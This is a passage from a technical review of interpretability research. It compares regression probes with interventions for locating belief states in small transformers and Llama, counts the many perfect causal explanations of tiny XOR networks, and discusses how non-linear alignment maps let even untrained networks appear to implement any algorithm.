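For each regression probe, the researchers calculated the smallest change to the activations that would make the probe output a chosen belief. They then compared the network's resulting next-symbol probabilities with the probabilities implied by that belief.

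| Method | Error in decoding the belief | Error in predictions after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The most accurate probe had almost no effect on the network. This is because of how regression chooses its weights. If the activations are described in terms of uncorrelated directions, the weight on each one is

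covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n),

where λ is the size of the penalty and n the number of examples. Ordinary regression has no penalty, so a direction that hardly varies can get a huge weight. For instance, a direction with variance and covariance both equal to 10⁻⁸ gets a weight of 1. If λ/n is 0.01, its weight falls to about 10⁻⁶. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. A tiny change along that direction satisfies the probe and leaves the network's predictions alone.

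Testing the probe on new data does not reveal this. On held-out sequences, the ordinary probe still decoded the belief about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe. Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by its intervention results, so the ridge probe's success in interventions is partly due to selection. But they fitted each candidate probe only to decode the belief, and the selected probe lay much closer to the DAS directions than the ordinary probe did.

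The intervention also tests only a small part of what a belief should do. It changes the activations at the end of the network, where the only remaining step is to convert them into output probabilities. It shows that the network's prediction depends on the belief at that point, but it can't affect how the network processes later symbols.

### Changing what a predictor believes

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested more of a belief's consequences in *Beliefs in Feedback*. They trained transformers on two interacting processes, each of which takes the other's output as input. If the beliefs about the two processes start out independent, they can remain separate. Suppose one process has three hidden states, and the other has two hidden states and two possible outputs. A joint belief then needs 3 × 2 × 2 − 1 = 11 numbers, while two separate beliefs need (3 − 1) + (2 × 2 − 1) = 5.

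The trained network kept its beliefs about each process in separate subspaces. The researchers replaced the belief about one process with the belief from another sequence, and checked the joint prediction against Bayes' rule. This closed about 98% of the gap between no effect and complete success. Mixing the old and new beliefs produced intermediate predictions, which suggests that the network uses the belief as a quantity rather than just memorizing some cases. The beliefs are modular in that an experimenter can change each one separately. However, Ehrlich and colleagues could steer the network effectively for some, but not all, of the processes they tried.

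A belief should also affect several predictions at once. In the sensor device, a first reading of 1 raises the probability of a fault to 0.8 and the probability that the second sensor will also read 1 to 0.68. Changing the belief to 0.5 should therefore lower both probabilities to 0.5. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) applies this kind of test to networks that observe one effect of a hidden cause. Moving the internal state along the belief direction changed the predictions about the cause and its other effect together, as Bayes' rule requires. This is better evidence of a belief than a change in one output, which could come from a variable that affects only that output.

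The same approach works to some extent in a language model that makes recommendations. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), the researchers averaged the model's internal states over 500 examples with a strong belief about some feature, then inserted the average into the model. The recommendation changed to the one the new belief implies, while inserting a random vector had almost no effect. But the interventions had to be large, so they may have pushed the model into states it would not normally reach.

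A weak effect doesn't always count against a belief variable, because if all hidden states produce nearly the same symbols, even a perfect predictor's output will hardly depend on its belief. X swapped internal states between sequences and measured how much more the predictions changed when the two sequences seemed to be in different hidden states. The difference was 0.227 when the hidden states were easy to tell apart, 0.072 in a harder version, and 0.002 in the hardest. The observed effect needs to be compared with the one that Bayes' rule predicts, as Ehrlich and colleagues did.

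### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding's three conditions for representation are information, use and possible misrepresentation. Both kinds of belief variable meet the information condition. A label at Llama's last token identifies the drink the character believes is in the container, and regression recovers the posterior from the Mess3 network.

The second condition requires more care. When Harding degrades the information to see whether performance suffers, the intervention must reduce it for every successful probe that could plausibly reflect how the rest of the network reads it. A researcher who relied only on the ordinary regression probe in the Mess3 experiments would wrongly conclude that the network does not use the belief, because the network reads it along other directions. Harding also requires the intervention to leave other properties unchanged. Replacing Llama's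 whole internal state at a token does not guarantee this, although a change in something unrelated would not easily explain the answer "beer".

Training can also make a network stop using information that it still represents. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) distinguishes three effects of later training on a belief. The training can erase a distinction from the network's internal states, leave the distinction there but stop the network's behavior from depending on it, or merely rescale it, so that the network still represents and uses it. A probe alone would miss the second change because the distinction is still present in the internal states.

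An interchange intervention can test the third condition by deliberately causing a misrepresentation. Suppose a network that predicts Mess3 perfectly has just seen its first symbol, A. Its belief should be (0.77, 0.11, 0.11), and it should give A a probability of 0.67 as the next symbol. We replace this belief with (0.11, 0.77, 0.11), taken from a run that began with B. The network now gives B a probability of 0.67 and A only 0.16, although A is still the most likely next symbol.

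We can measure the damage by the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the symbol that comes next. This loss rises from 0.86 to 1.58. A network that gave all three symbols equal probability would score 1.10, so the false belief is worse than having no information. Putting the correct belief back reduces the loss to 0.86. Harding tests for misrepresentation in this way, by checking whether correcting the internal state improves the output.

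The error has specific content, because random noise would also increase the loss but would not produce the predictions that suit a sequence beginning with B. As with the sensor device's register, the inserted belief would be wrong even if it happened to match the true state.

The swap in Llama has the same structure. After the label for the second drink changes to "first", the model answers that Carla believes the cup contains beer, which is false in the story but follows from the false label. Harding's test could also apply to mistakes that arise naturally. Llama gets about 5% of these questions wrong, and a researcher could insert the correct label in those cases to see whether the answer improves. Prakash and colleagues used only stories for which the model answered the questions correctly.

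### Whether a causal role is enough

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like state in a language model should meet four standards, each to some degree. These are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The standards are meant for what the model itself treats as true, so they apply only indirectly to a story character's beliefs. If a character wrongly believes that a bottle contains beer, the model's own accurate belief would be that the character believes this.

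Accuracy means that the state should usually be right about questions where we expect the model to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring instead that a belief be reasonable given the evidence, but rejected this because reasonableness is hard to judge for a model trained on much of the internet. They allow that this standard may suit models trained on artificial data. Data from hidden Markov processes is a good example, since Bayes' rule gives the one belief that the evidence supports.

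Coherence requires probabilities to obey the usual axioms and beliefs to stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. Some apparent coherence comes from the probe. When researchers fit a linear regression to probabilities that always sum to 1, the decoded values also sum to 1, regardless of the network. In the story task, a coherent model that answers "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains should also answer "no" when asked whether he believes it contains coffee. The lookback study's questions all ask what a container holds, so they don't test this.

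Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. The lookback results on this are mixed. Llama seems to use the same mechanism for both sets of stories, but the subspaces that hold the labels differ considerably between them, so a subspace found on one set can't simply serve as a belief detector for the other. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept a more complicated method if researchers could reliably use it to find the right subspace.

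Herrmann and Levinstein's last standard, use, requires the state to play a role appropriate for belief. A functionalist would reply that a belief needs nothing more, because its causes and effects make it a belief. Geiger and colleagues describe a related view of representation, on which a state's content depends on both what produces it and what it affects. On this view, accuracy and coherence are already part of the state's role, because accuracy concerns how the world affects the state and coherence concerns how the state relates to others. Uniformity is different, but Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, one that makes a representation useful to researchers.

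This reply is persuasive, but it makes the test harder to pass, because a swap that changes one answer tests only part of the variable's causal role. In the Zero-One-Random process, an experimenter could let a network read 1 and then 0, and replace its belief with the one it would hold after reading 0 and then 1. The next prediction should stay the same. But if the next symbol is 0, the network should then predict another 0, whereas without the swap it would have predicted 1. A variable that stored only the next prediction would fail this test.

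A transformer might also fail, even if it predicts perfectly in normal use. It can still read the original 1 and 0, so it could recompute the correct belief from them at the next position, regardless of the edit. Each belief would then have the right value and the right effect on the next prediction, but the old belief would play no part in producing the new one. Whether such a state has the causal role of a belief depends on whether that role includes being updated, or only being correct at each moment.

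## An XOR network with many perfect explanations

A swap test compares a network with one high-level model at a time, so a network that passes with one model might pass equally well with another. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases by training networks small enough that they could list and test each candidate explanation.

### Two formulas and six neurons

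Their main example computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. Two of them are

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The first formula checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. The second checks for each of the two cases where the inputs differ.

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
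|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and always gives the right answer. For each formula, Méloux and colleagues tried matching the intermediate variables to every possible group of neurons, and kept the mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1. They found 159 perfect minimal mappings, where "minimal" means that nested groups of neurons don't count as separate mappings. Both formulas had perfect mappings. This is not very surprising, because XOR has only four inputs, so each variable has 16 pairs of base and source inputs.

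The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from parts of the network. They removed neurons and connections in every combination and found 85 sub-networks that compute XOR on their own. They then looked for consistent ways to read each remaining neuron as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 per sub-network, or about 45,500 in total.

Other small networks trained on XOR and similar gates followed the same pattern. The table shows how the median counts grew with network size, excluding networks for which the search found no explanation.

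| Neurons per hidden layer | Perfect minimal mappings | Readings of sub-networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 38 |
| 5 | 3,700 | 910,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a sub-network. Networks of a fixed size had fewer of both when they had to learn several gates at once, probably because they had fewer spare neurons. This effect was significant up to four gates but not beyond.

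### What the counts include

The two totals come from tests of different strictness. A reading of a sub-network only has to fit the activations that ordinary inputs produce. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one sub-network, in which the output neuron receives two signals from the layer below. In one reading, the output is "not the first signal". In another, it is "the second signal and not the first". These differ only when both signals are 0, which never happens on ordinary inputs. A swap can make both signals 0 by copying the second signal from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1). The two readings then predict different outputs, so at most one can pass. Many of the 45,500 readings might fail such a test.

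The network that contains this sub-network also has 12 perfect mappings, which belong to four of the 56 formulas tested. All 12 are versions of a single idea that uses the variables "A or B" and "A and B", or their negations. They differ in which value of a variable is labeled 1, in which neuron holds "A or B", or in whether they add a redundant check at the end.

A large number of perfect explanations is weak evidence that they seriously disagree. Two explanations can differ because one relabels a variable's values, because they locate the same variable in different places, or because they use rival variables that lead to different predictions.

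### Relabelled values

In the network with 12 mappings, the same neuron can stand for "both inputs are 1" or for "not both", depending on which of its activations count as 1. This choice changes the formula but not the predicted result of any swap.

In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir describe an electronic gate whose output voltage is low only if both input voltages are low. The gate computes "or" if a high voltage means "true", but "and" if a high voltage means "false". Similarly, a machine that adds numbers becomes a multiplier if each number x stands for 2ˣ. Slide rules multiply this way, by adding lengths.

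Papayannopoulos and colleagues distinguish relabelling from choosing which physical states to group together. Their gate has a middle range of voltages, which an observer can group with either the high range or the low one. Similarly, a neuron in the XOR networks can be read as "not both" or as "neither", depending on where the observer divides its activations. These two readings differ whenever exactly one input is 1, so regrouping, unlike relabelling, can produce a rival variable.

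### The same variable in several places

Either of two neurons in the 12-mapping network can serve as "A or B". Larger networks may also contain spare copies of a variable, but these are harder to identify.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied small language models answering two-step riddles. One riddle leads from *The Lion King* to Simba, and from Simba to the correct answer, Scar. Yavuz also asked the models a simpler question, who the film's main character is, and copied the activations of 12 neurons from that question into the riddle. The models then tended to answer "Simba" instead. Yavuz next tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Across three models, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

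This doesn't establish that the models keep two copies of a variable. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so each subset may supply part of the push toward "Simba", and that part may be enough when the model is unsure. Consistent with this explanation, separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model weakly preferred the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it strongly preferred it. However, Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the results.

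Whole circuits can also differ without being competing explanations. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying a token from earlier in a sequence. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections. But connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and interchange interventions indicated that the internal states could be swapped for one another. The researchers conclude that the extraction method returns one of many equivalent circuits each time.

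*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis instead of the tokens and reached a different result. The circuits it compared came from different but defensible analytic choices, and they were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore can't tell from a difference in structure alone whether two circuits are rival explanations, and they have to test each circuit in the conditions that produced the other.

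### Rival variables

The two XOR formulas differ in more than labels or location. A small hand-built network can illustrate how both could fit perfectly. Its first layer has three units:

u1 = (A or B), u2 = (A and B), u3 = A

The second layer has two:

v1 = u3 − u2, v2 = u1 − u3

The network outputs 1 if v1 + v2 is more than 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

On ordinary inputs, v1 equals "A and not B", and v2 equals "B and not A", so swapping v1 or v2 has the effect that the second formula predicts. The sum v1 + v2 also equals u1 − u2, because u3 cancels out. This difference is 1 only when u1 is 1 and u2 is 0, so swapping u1 or u2 has the effect that the first formula predicts. Each formula is an exact, constructive abstraction of the network. Both are correct because the network computes the first formula's variables and then uses them to compute the second's.

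Other XOR networks fit only one of the formulas. In the hand-built equality network, the units h1 and h2 hold "A and not B" and "B and not A" for the first pair of inputs. Both units are 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so they don't determine "A or B". The hidden layer of a network that used only these two units to compute XOR would match the second formula but not the first.

### A count or a belief

Relabelled values can turn into rival variables when circumstances change. The sensor device's count and belief are an example, since swaps cannot tell them apart while the sensors' accuracy is fixed. To extend the example to any number of readings, let N be the number of readings of 1 minus the number of readings of 0. At an accuracy of 0.8, a reading of 1 multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a reading of 0 divides them by 4. The odds start at 1, so they become 4ᴺ, and the probability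 is

P = 4ᴺ / (1 + 4ᴺ).

Adding 1 to the count is the same operation as multiplying the odds by 4, just as the adding machine was also a multiplier.

More swaps of the same kind would not help. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive how many trials it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism with an error probability of at most α. On average, this requires at least

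ln(1/α) / D

trials, where D measures how much information the best available experiment gives, per trial, against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false. If that mechanism produces the same results in every available experiment, D is 0, and no number of trials is enough. This is the situation with the count and the belief.

Changing the accuracy of the sensors to 0.9 makes a better experiment possible. Each reading of 1 now multiplies the odds by 9.

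| Net count N | P at accuracy 0.8 | P at accuracy 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

If the threshold for stopping the machine is 0.85 and the net count is 1, a device that tracks the belief should let the machine run at the old accuracy and stop it at the new one. A device that only compares the count with a fixed cutoff will do the same thing at both accuracies.

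The test is fair only if the device can get evidence that the accuracy has changed, because without that evidence even a perfect reasoner would keep its old belief. An operator could enter the new figure, or the device could measure that two sensors now agree 82% of the time instead of 68%.

A correct response still wouldn't show that the register holds the belief. The device could store N and adjust the cutoff in its switch, stopping the machine when N exceeds

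ln(t / (1 − t)) / ln(a / (1 − a)),

where t is the threshold and a is the accuracy. For a threshold of 0.85, the cutoff is 1.25 at the old accuracy and 0.79 at the new one. This device always takes the same action as one that stores P.

Copying the register between runs with the two different accuracies shows whether it holds P or N. Suppose the source run has an accuracy of 0.9 and a net count of 1, and the base run has an accuracy of 0.8. If the register holds P, the copied value is 0.9, which is above the threshold of 0.85, so the device stops the machine. If the register holds N, the copied value is 1, which is below the cutoff of 1.25, so the machine runs.

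Feucht and colleagues used the same strategy when they moved states from Llama's calendar questions into addition problems. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend it in general. One intervention effect can fit several accounts of what a component does, so researchers should work out what each account predicts and look for an intervention where the predictions differ.

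### Whether there has to be one answer

Some philosophers see no problem in a system having several good explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the search for a "One True Decomposition" of a network. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without treating any one level as the real mechanism. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand, predict and intervene on the network for a given purpose.

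This answer works well for relabelled values and for the hand-built XOR network, where the better formula depends on which layer a researcher wants to change. It is less convincing for the enumeration results as a whole. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and approach to simplification, so a difference in purpose can't explain the conflict. They accept that uniqueness may not matter for predicting or controlling a network, but they think it matters for understanding one.

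Uniqueness can matter for prediction too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can diverge on new data. The count and the belief diverge as soon as the sensors improve, so someone planning to install better sensors would need to know which one the device uses.

Other criteria could help to choose between explanations that pass the same tests. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) gives most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and how hard an explanation is to vary. Simplicity would rule out the XOR formulas with a redundant check, but it helps little in choosing between the two formulas above, which are about equally simple. It could also mislead, since it would favor a count over a probability even if the device stores the probability.

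Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir are more optimistic. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, they argue that the methods scientists use to confirm physical hypotheses can also single out one computational description of a system. Experiments can single out one description in the sensor example, but only if someone thinks to vary the accuracy.

### Stricter criteria and wider tests

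Méloux and colleagues also suggest making the criteria stricter, such as by adding stronger constraints from causal abstraction or requiring explanations to pass several kinds of test. One such constraint would require an explanation to account for every low-level state. Constructive abstraction lets a researcher ignore some units, and each formula for the hand-built XOR network leaves out a whole layer. A model that covered all five units would have to include the variables of both formulas, so the two formulas would be stages of one explanation rather than rivals.

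The disadvantage is that the fuller model is nearly as complicated as the network. It can't consist of logic gates. If the input is (1, 0) and an experimenter sets u1 to 0, v2 becomes −1, which is neither true nor false, so the model has to describe the second layer with subtraction. In a large network, a model that accounted for every neuron would not be a useful simplification.

The counts fell when Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several gates, probably because a network that has to learn more has less room for spare structure. Testing in more conditions can also help by separating explanations that agree on the original task, as changing the sensor accuracy does. Neither approach guarantees a single explanation, and the enumeration results suggest that the benefit of extra training tasks may level off.

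Researchers can also make claims that don't depend on an explanation being unique. For example, the claim that some set of at most three components carries the answer remains true even if several such sets exist. He and colleagues established 220 of 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They also showed that accuracy alone doesn't determine the size of the smallest set that carries the answer. They trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s, and all were perfectly accurate. The smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

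### When two interpretations are equivalent

Counting explanations requires a rule for when two of them are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if any system that implements either one also implements the other.

This rule gives sensible results for the examples above. "A and B" and "not both" are equivalent, because any network that holds one also holds the other under reversed labels. The two XOR formulas are not equivalent, even though one network implements both, because another network implements only the second. The count and the belief are equivalent only when the accuracy is fixed, so equivalence depends on the range of situations considered.

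Whether two interpretations count as equivalent also depends on which alignment maps are allowed. If any map were allowed, nearly any network would implement nearly any interpretation, so almost all interpretations would be equivalent. Sun and Toneva therefore define equivalence relative to a chosen class of maps.

Listing every implementation is impossible in practice, so they developed an approximate test that compares two networks without first interpreting either. The test makes altered versions of each network by changing components that don't affect its behavior on the task. It checks whether each network's internal states resemble those of its own altered versions more than those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. The score, called congruity, is near 0 if each network consistently resembles its own altered versions more, and near 1 if there is no such tendency.

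To check the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two count its entries. They built 100 networks for each algorithm. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

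They then applied the test to language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and the Pythia models share another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, but two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

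The language-model test also relies on those earlier studies for its altered versions, which Sun and Toneva made by changing components that the studies had placed outside the circuit. If a model contains several adequate circuits, as the XOR networks do, choosing a different one would produce different altered versions and possibly a different score.

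## Untrained networks that pass for any algorithm

When Méloux and colleagues matched formulas to XOR networks, each variable had to correspond to a group of whole neurons. Using an alignment map to transform the neurons' activations first allows many more possible matches. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, almost every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for it. In experiments, Sutter, Minder and colleagues also found near-perfect matches in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

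### Five conditions

In the theorem, an algorithm is a high-level model with the same inputs and outputs as the network and any number of intermediate variables. The only interventions are those that copy values from actual runs, including runs in which an experimenter has already swapped something. For all such interventions, the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of the network if five conditions hold:

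1. The possible inputs are countable, like the whole numbers.
2. No two inputs share a hidden state in any layer.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each answer, some hidden state in that layer makes the network clearly prefer it.
4. The algorithm fits the network's order. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, with earlier variables in earlier layers, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
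5. The network solves the task, so it gives the algorithm's answer on every input.

Text and digital images meet the first condition. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights meets the second with probability 1, keeping all its inputs distinct even though ReLU can turn different numbers into the same 0. The proof assumes that the transformer's numbers have unlimited precision. They also found no collisions in their small equality networks. Systems with little memory don't meet the second condition, because they have to merge inputs. A language model could in theory fail the third condition by having words that it can never rank first, but this seems to be rare in practice.

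The fifth condition limits "every algorithm" to algorithms that give the right answers. For a network that sorts lists, the theorem allows a match with every sorting method that fits inside the network, whichever method the network uses, but not with an algorithm that reverses lists.

### A map that contains the answers

The proof builds the alignment map one layer at a time. In each layer, the map has to handle both the hidden states that ordinary runs produce and the mixtures that swaps create.

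The map re-encodes each ordinary state so that every coordinate on its own identifies the whole state. This is possible because there are only countably many ordinary states but uncountably many real numbers, so each state can have its own number in every coordinate. The coordinate assigned to a variable then contains everything about the input, including that variable's value. The spare coordinate, which no swap changes, also contains everything about the input.

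After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source and the spare coordinate identifies the base. No ordinary run produces this combination, so the map can be built to convert it back into any unused hidden state from which the network gives the answer that the algorithm requires. There are always enough such states, because if the network scores one answer clearly above the others in one state, it also does so in all states close enough to that one, and there are uncountably many of those.

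For example, a network with two hidden units can compute the XOR of A and B by storing the answer in the first unit and A in the second, then copying the first unit to the output. The algorithm instead stores A in a variable V and outputs 1 if V differs from B. The second unit is the obvious candidate for V, but replacing its value with the one from the source input never changes the network's answer. The network therefore agrees with the algorithm on only 8 of the 16 pairs of base and source inputs, those where both inputs have the same A.

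We number the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) from 1 to 4. Suppose the alignment map converts the hidden state for input 1 to (1, 1), for input 2 to (2, 2), and so on. Swapping the first coordinate from source 3 into base 2 gives (3, 2). The table shows the hidden state that each combination maps back to. The first number in each cell is the network's answer after the swap.

| | Base 1: (0,0) | Base 2: (0,1) | Base 3: (1,0) | Base 4: (1,1) |
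|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1: (0,0) | (0, 0) | (1, 12) | (0, 13) | (1, 14) |
| Source 2: (0,1) | (0, 21) | (1, 0) | (0, 23) | (1, 24) |
| Source 3: (1,0) | (1, 31) | (0, 32) | (1, 1) | (0, 34) |
| Source 4: (1,1) | (1, 41) | (0, 42) | (1, 43) | (0, 1) |

The diagonal contains the network's four ordinary states. In the other twelve cells, the first number is the algorithm's answer, and the second is an arbitrary label that keeps the states distinct. For base 2 and source 3, the algorithm has V = 1 and B = 1, so it outputs 0, which is the first number in that cell. All 16 swaps now agree with the algorithm.

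Matching a different algorithm only requires changing the table's entries. Suppose V is "A and B", and the output is "(A or B) and not V". For the same base and source, V is 0 and the output should be 1, so the cell (0, 32) becomes (1, 32). Whoever fills in the table has to work out the algorithm's output for every pair. The algorithm is therefore in the map rather than the network, which only returns the outputs already worked out.

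The table also shows why a network could pass even if it can't do the task. If the network got an input wrong, only that input's diagonal entry would be wrong, because the map supplies the answers everywhere else. With many inputs, a random test almost never pairs an input with itself, so it would rarely check that entry.

### Matches in random networks

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that training could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the DAS experiments with maps of different complexity. The simplest kind leaves the neurons unchanged. Another kind, which DAS normally uses, is a linear transformation that preserves lengths and angles. The most complex are reversible neural networks, which become more flexible as they gain layers and units.

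On the equality task, linear maps gave results like those of the original DAS study. The match between network and algorithm was much worse in the third layer, which seemed to show where in the network the two equalities exist as separate variables. With a ten-layer reversible map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. If every layer retains the whole input, a flexible enough map can compute the equalities from any layer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* makes the related point that, for exact transformations in general, agreement under interventions is not enough to tell where the low-level system represents each variable.

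In equality networks with random weights, the most complex map reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80% in the best of five runs. Doing nothing would score about 50%, so the map closed more than 60% of the gap to a perfect match. As the networks trained, simpler maps gradually caught up.

For a more realistic task, the researchers used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is the indirect object, Juana. The algorithm chooses a name using one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order in the second sentence as in the first.

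Only the two larger models learned the task. With non-linear maps, however, the algorithm matched models of all four sizes perfectly when their weights were random. It also matched the trained versions of the two small models, though less well. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the internal states of these small models come to point in similar directions, making it harder for a map to extract information from them. If so, the score depends more on how easily a map can recover the input than on whether the network can do the task.

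The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map matched it almost perfectly at every step, including before training. Maps with one or two layers matched it perfectly only later, and linear maps came close only once training was complete.

These maps also worked on test prompts that were not in the training data, so they were not simple lookup tables. But the training and test prompts used the same names, and IIA was low when the researchers tested the maps on new names. Presumably the maps had learned to compute the answer themselves, but only for the names used in training.

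One search failed even with a non-linear map. On the equality task, the score for a variable that stores the first object stayed around 50%, although the theorem implies that a match exists. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible network was too small, because the object's identity seemed to be present in the hidden states. Geiger, Harding and Icard see the failure as a sign of how complicated the required maps are. Both explanations may be right, so a failed search can reflect the limits of the search as well as the absence of a variable.

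### Too strict or too permissive

Restricting the test to linear maps can make it miss variables that a network uses. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. Some networks encoded a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length. If the same symbol appears in two positions, both copies lie on the same line, so no linear subspace holds just one of them and a linear search would miss the variable.

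With unrestricted maps, on the other hand, a search can find variables that the network does not use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Comparing the two kinds of map does not resolve the dilemma, because the results depend on an assumption about how networks store information, and how they do so is often what researchers want to find out.

In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score rose with the model's accuracy, while the eight-layer map's score was high throughout. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this means the model stores the variable linearly, but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have contributed part of the solution.

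It is unclear how often the problem arises in practice. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which interventions have confirmed that a pretrained large language model stores a variable non-linearly. The representation of the Othello board seemed non-linear until Nanda and colleagues changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours". A failed linear search may therefore be a reason to reconsider the high-level variable before trying a more powerful map.

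### Limiting the map

One response, in the revised version of Geiger, Harding and Icard's paper, is to define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations. A network might then implement the equality circuit relative to rotations but not relative to the identity map. This makes claims comparable but leaves open which class is suitable.

One reason to prefer linear maps is that the next layer of a network usually begins by taking weighted sums, so it can easily read information that is stored linearly. Sun and Toneva allow only linear maps that never make a vector longer. This excludes probes like the one that read beliefs from the Mess3 network by hugely amplifying a direction with almost no variance. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linearity alone does not guarantee that a variable is real.

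A more flexible approach allows complex maps but penalizes their complexity. The lookup map would do badly because it needs a separate entry for every ordered pair of different inputs, which means 12 entries for four inputs and 999,000 for a thousand. The rotation that recovers the two bits stored at an angle needs only one number.

Between these extremes, someone has to decide how much accuracy is worth how much complexity. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, because a powerful probe can learn a task instead of revealing what a network has learned. They tried several solutions:

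- In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang also trained probes on arbitrary labels, and gave a probe credit only for how much better it did on the real ones.
- In 2020, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues proposed reporting the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity.
- In the same year, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov combined the two into one number, the length of the shortest message that conveys the labels to someone who already has the internal states.

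Sutter and colleagues point out that this debate was never settled. Researchers have since applied Hewitt and Liang's control to causal abstraction, and an untrained network is another possible comparison. In the largest Pythia model, the eight-layer map scores almost as high before the model is trained as after, so its high score on the trained model is not evidence of what the model learned.

However, that comparison can't show that the variable is absent. Suppose the trained model stores the variable in a complicated way. A map powerful enough to find it might also succeed on the random network by computing the variable from the input. The difference between the two scores would then be small even though the trained model does store the variable.

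### Predicting new inputs

The experiment with new names suggests judging a map by how well it works on inputs unlike those used to fit it. A lookup table fitted to four inputs fails this test because it has no entry for a fifth.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether known variables can help predict when a language model will be right. They used high-level models that earlier studies had checked and located the variables with DAS, so all their maps were linear. In one task, a model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The researchers fitted their method on prices in dollars, then replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. The model became less accurate, although the change should not matter.

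Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions to estimate whether a new answer is correct:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record its answer.
2. Copy the internal state for the relevant variable into runs on familiar prompts.
3. Measure how strongly the model now favors the recorded answer in those runs.

For example, suppose the model says that an item priced at 8 lira lies between 5 and 10. If copying the variable into dollar prompts also makes the model answer "yes", it has probably processed the new prompt in its usual way. If the copied state has no consistent effect, the "yes" may have come from somewhere else. In symbols, with V for the variable, Y for the answer and B for the rest of the internal state, the method estimates

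P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)],

the probability of the answer given the variable, averaged over many different backgrounds.

The second method, value probing, measures how far the variable's state lies from the boundary between two values, assuming that a clear value indicates a reliable answer. It doesn't use swaps at prediction time.

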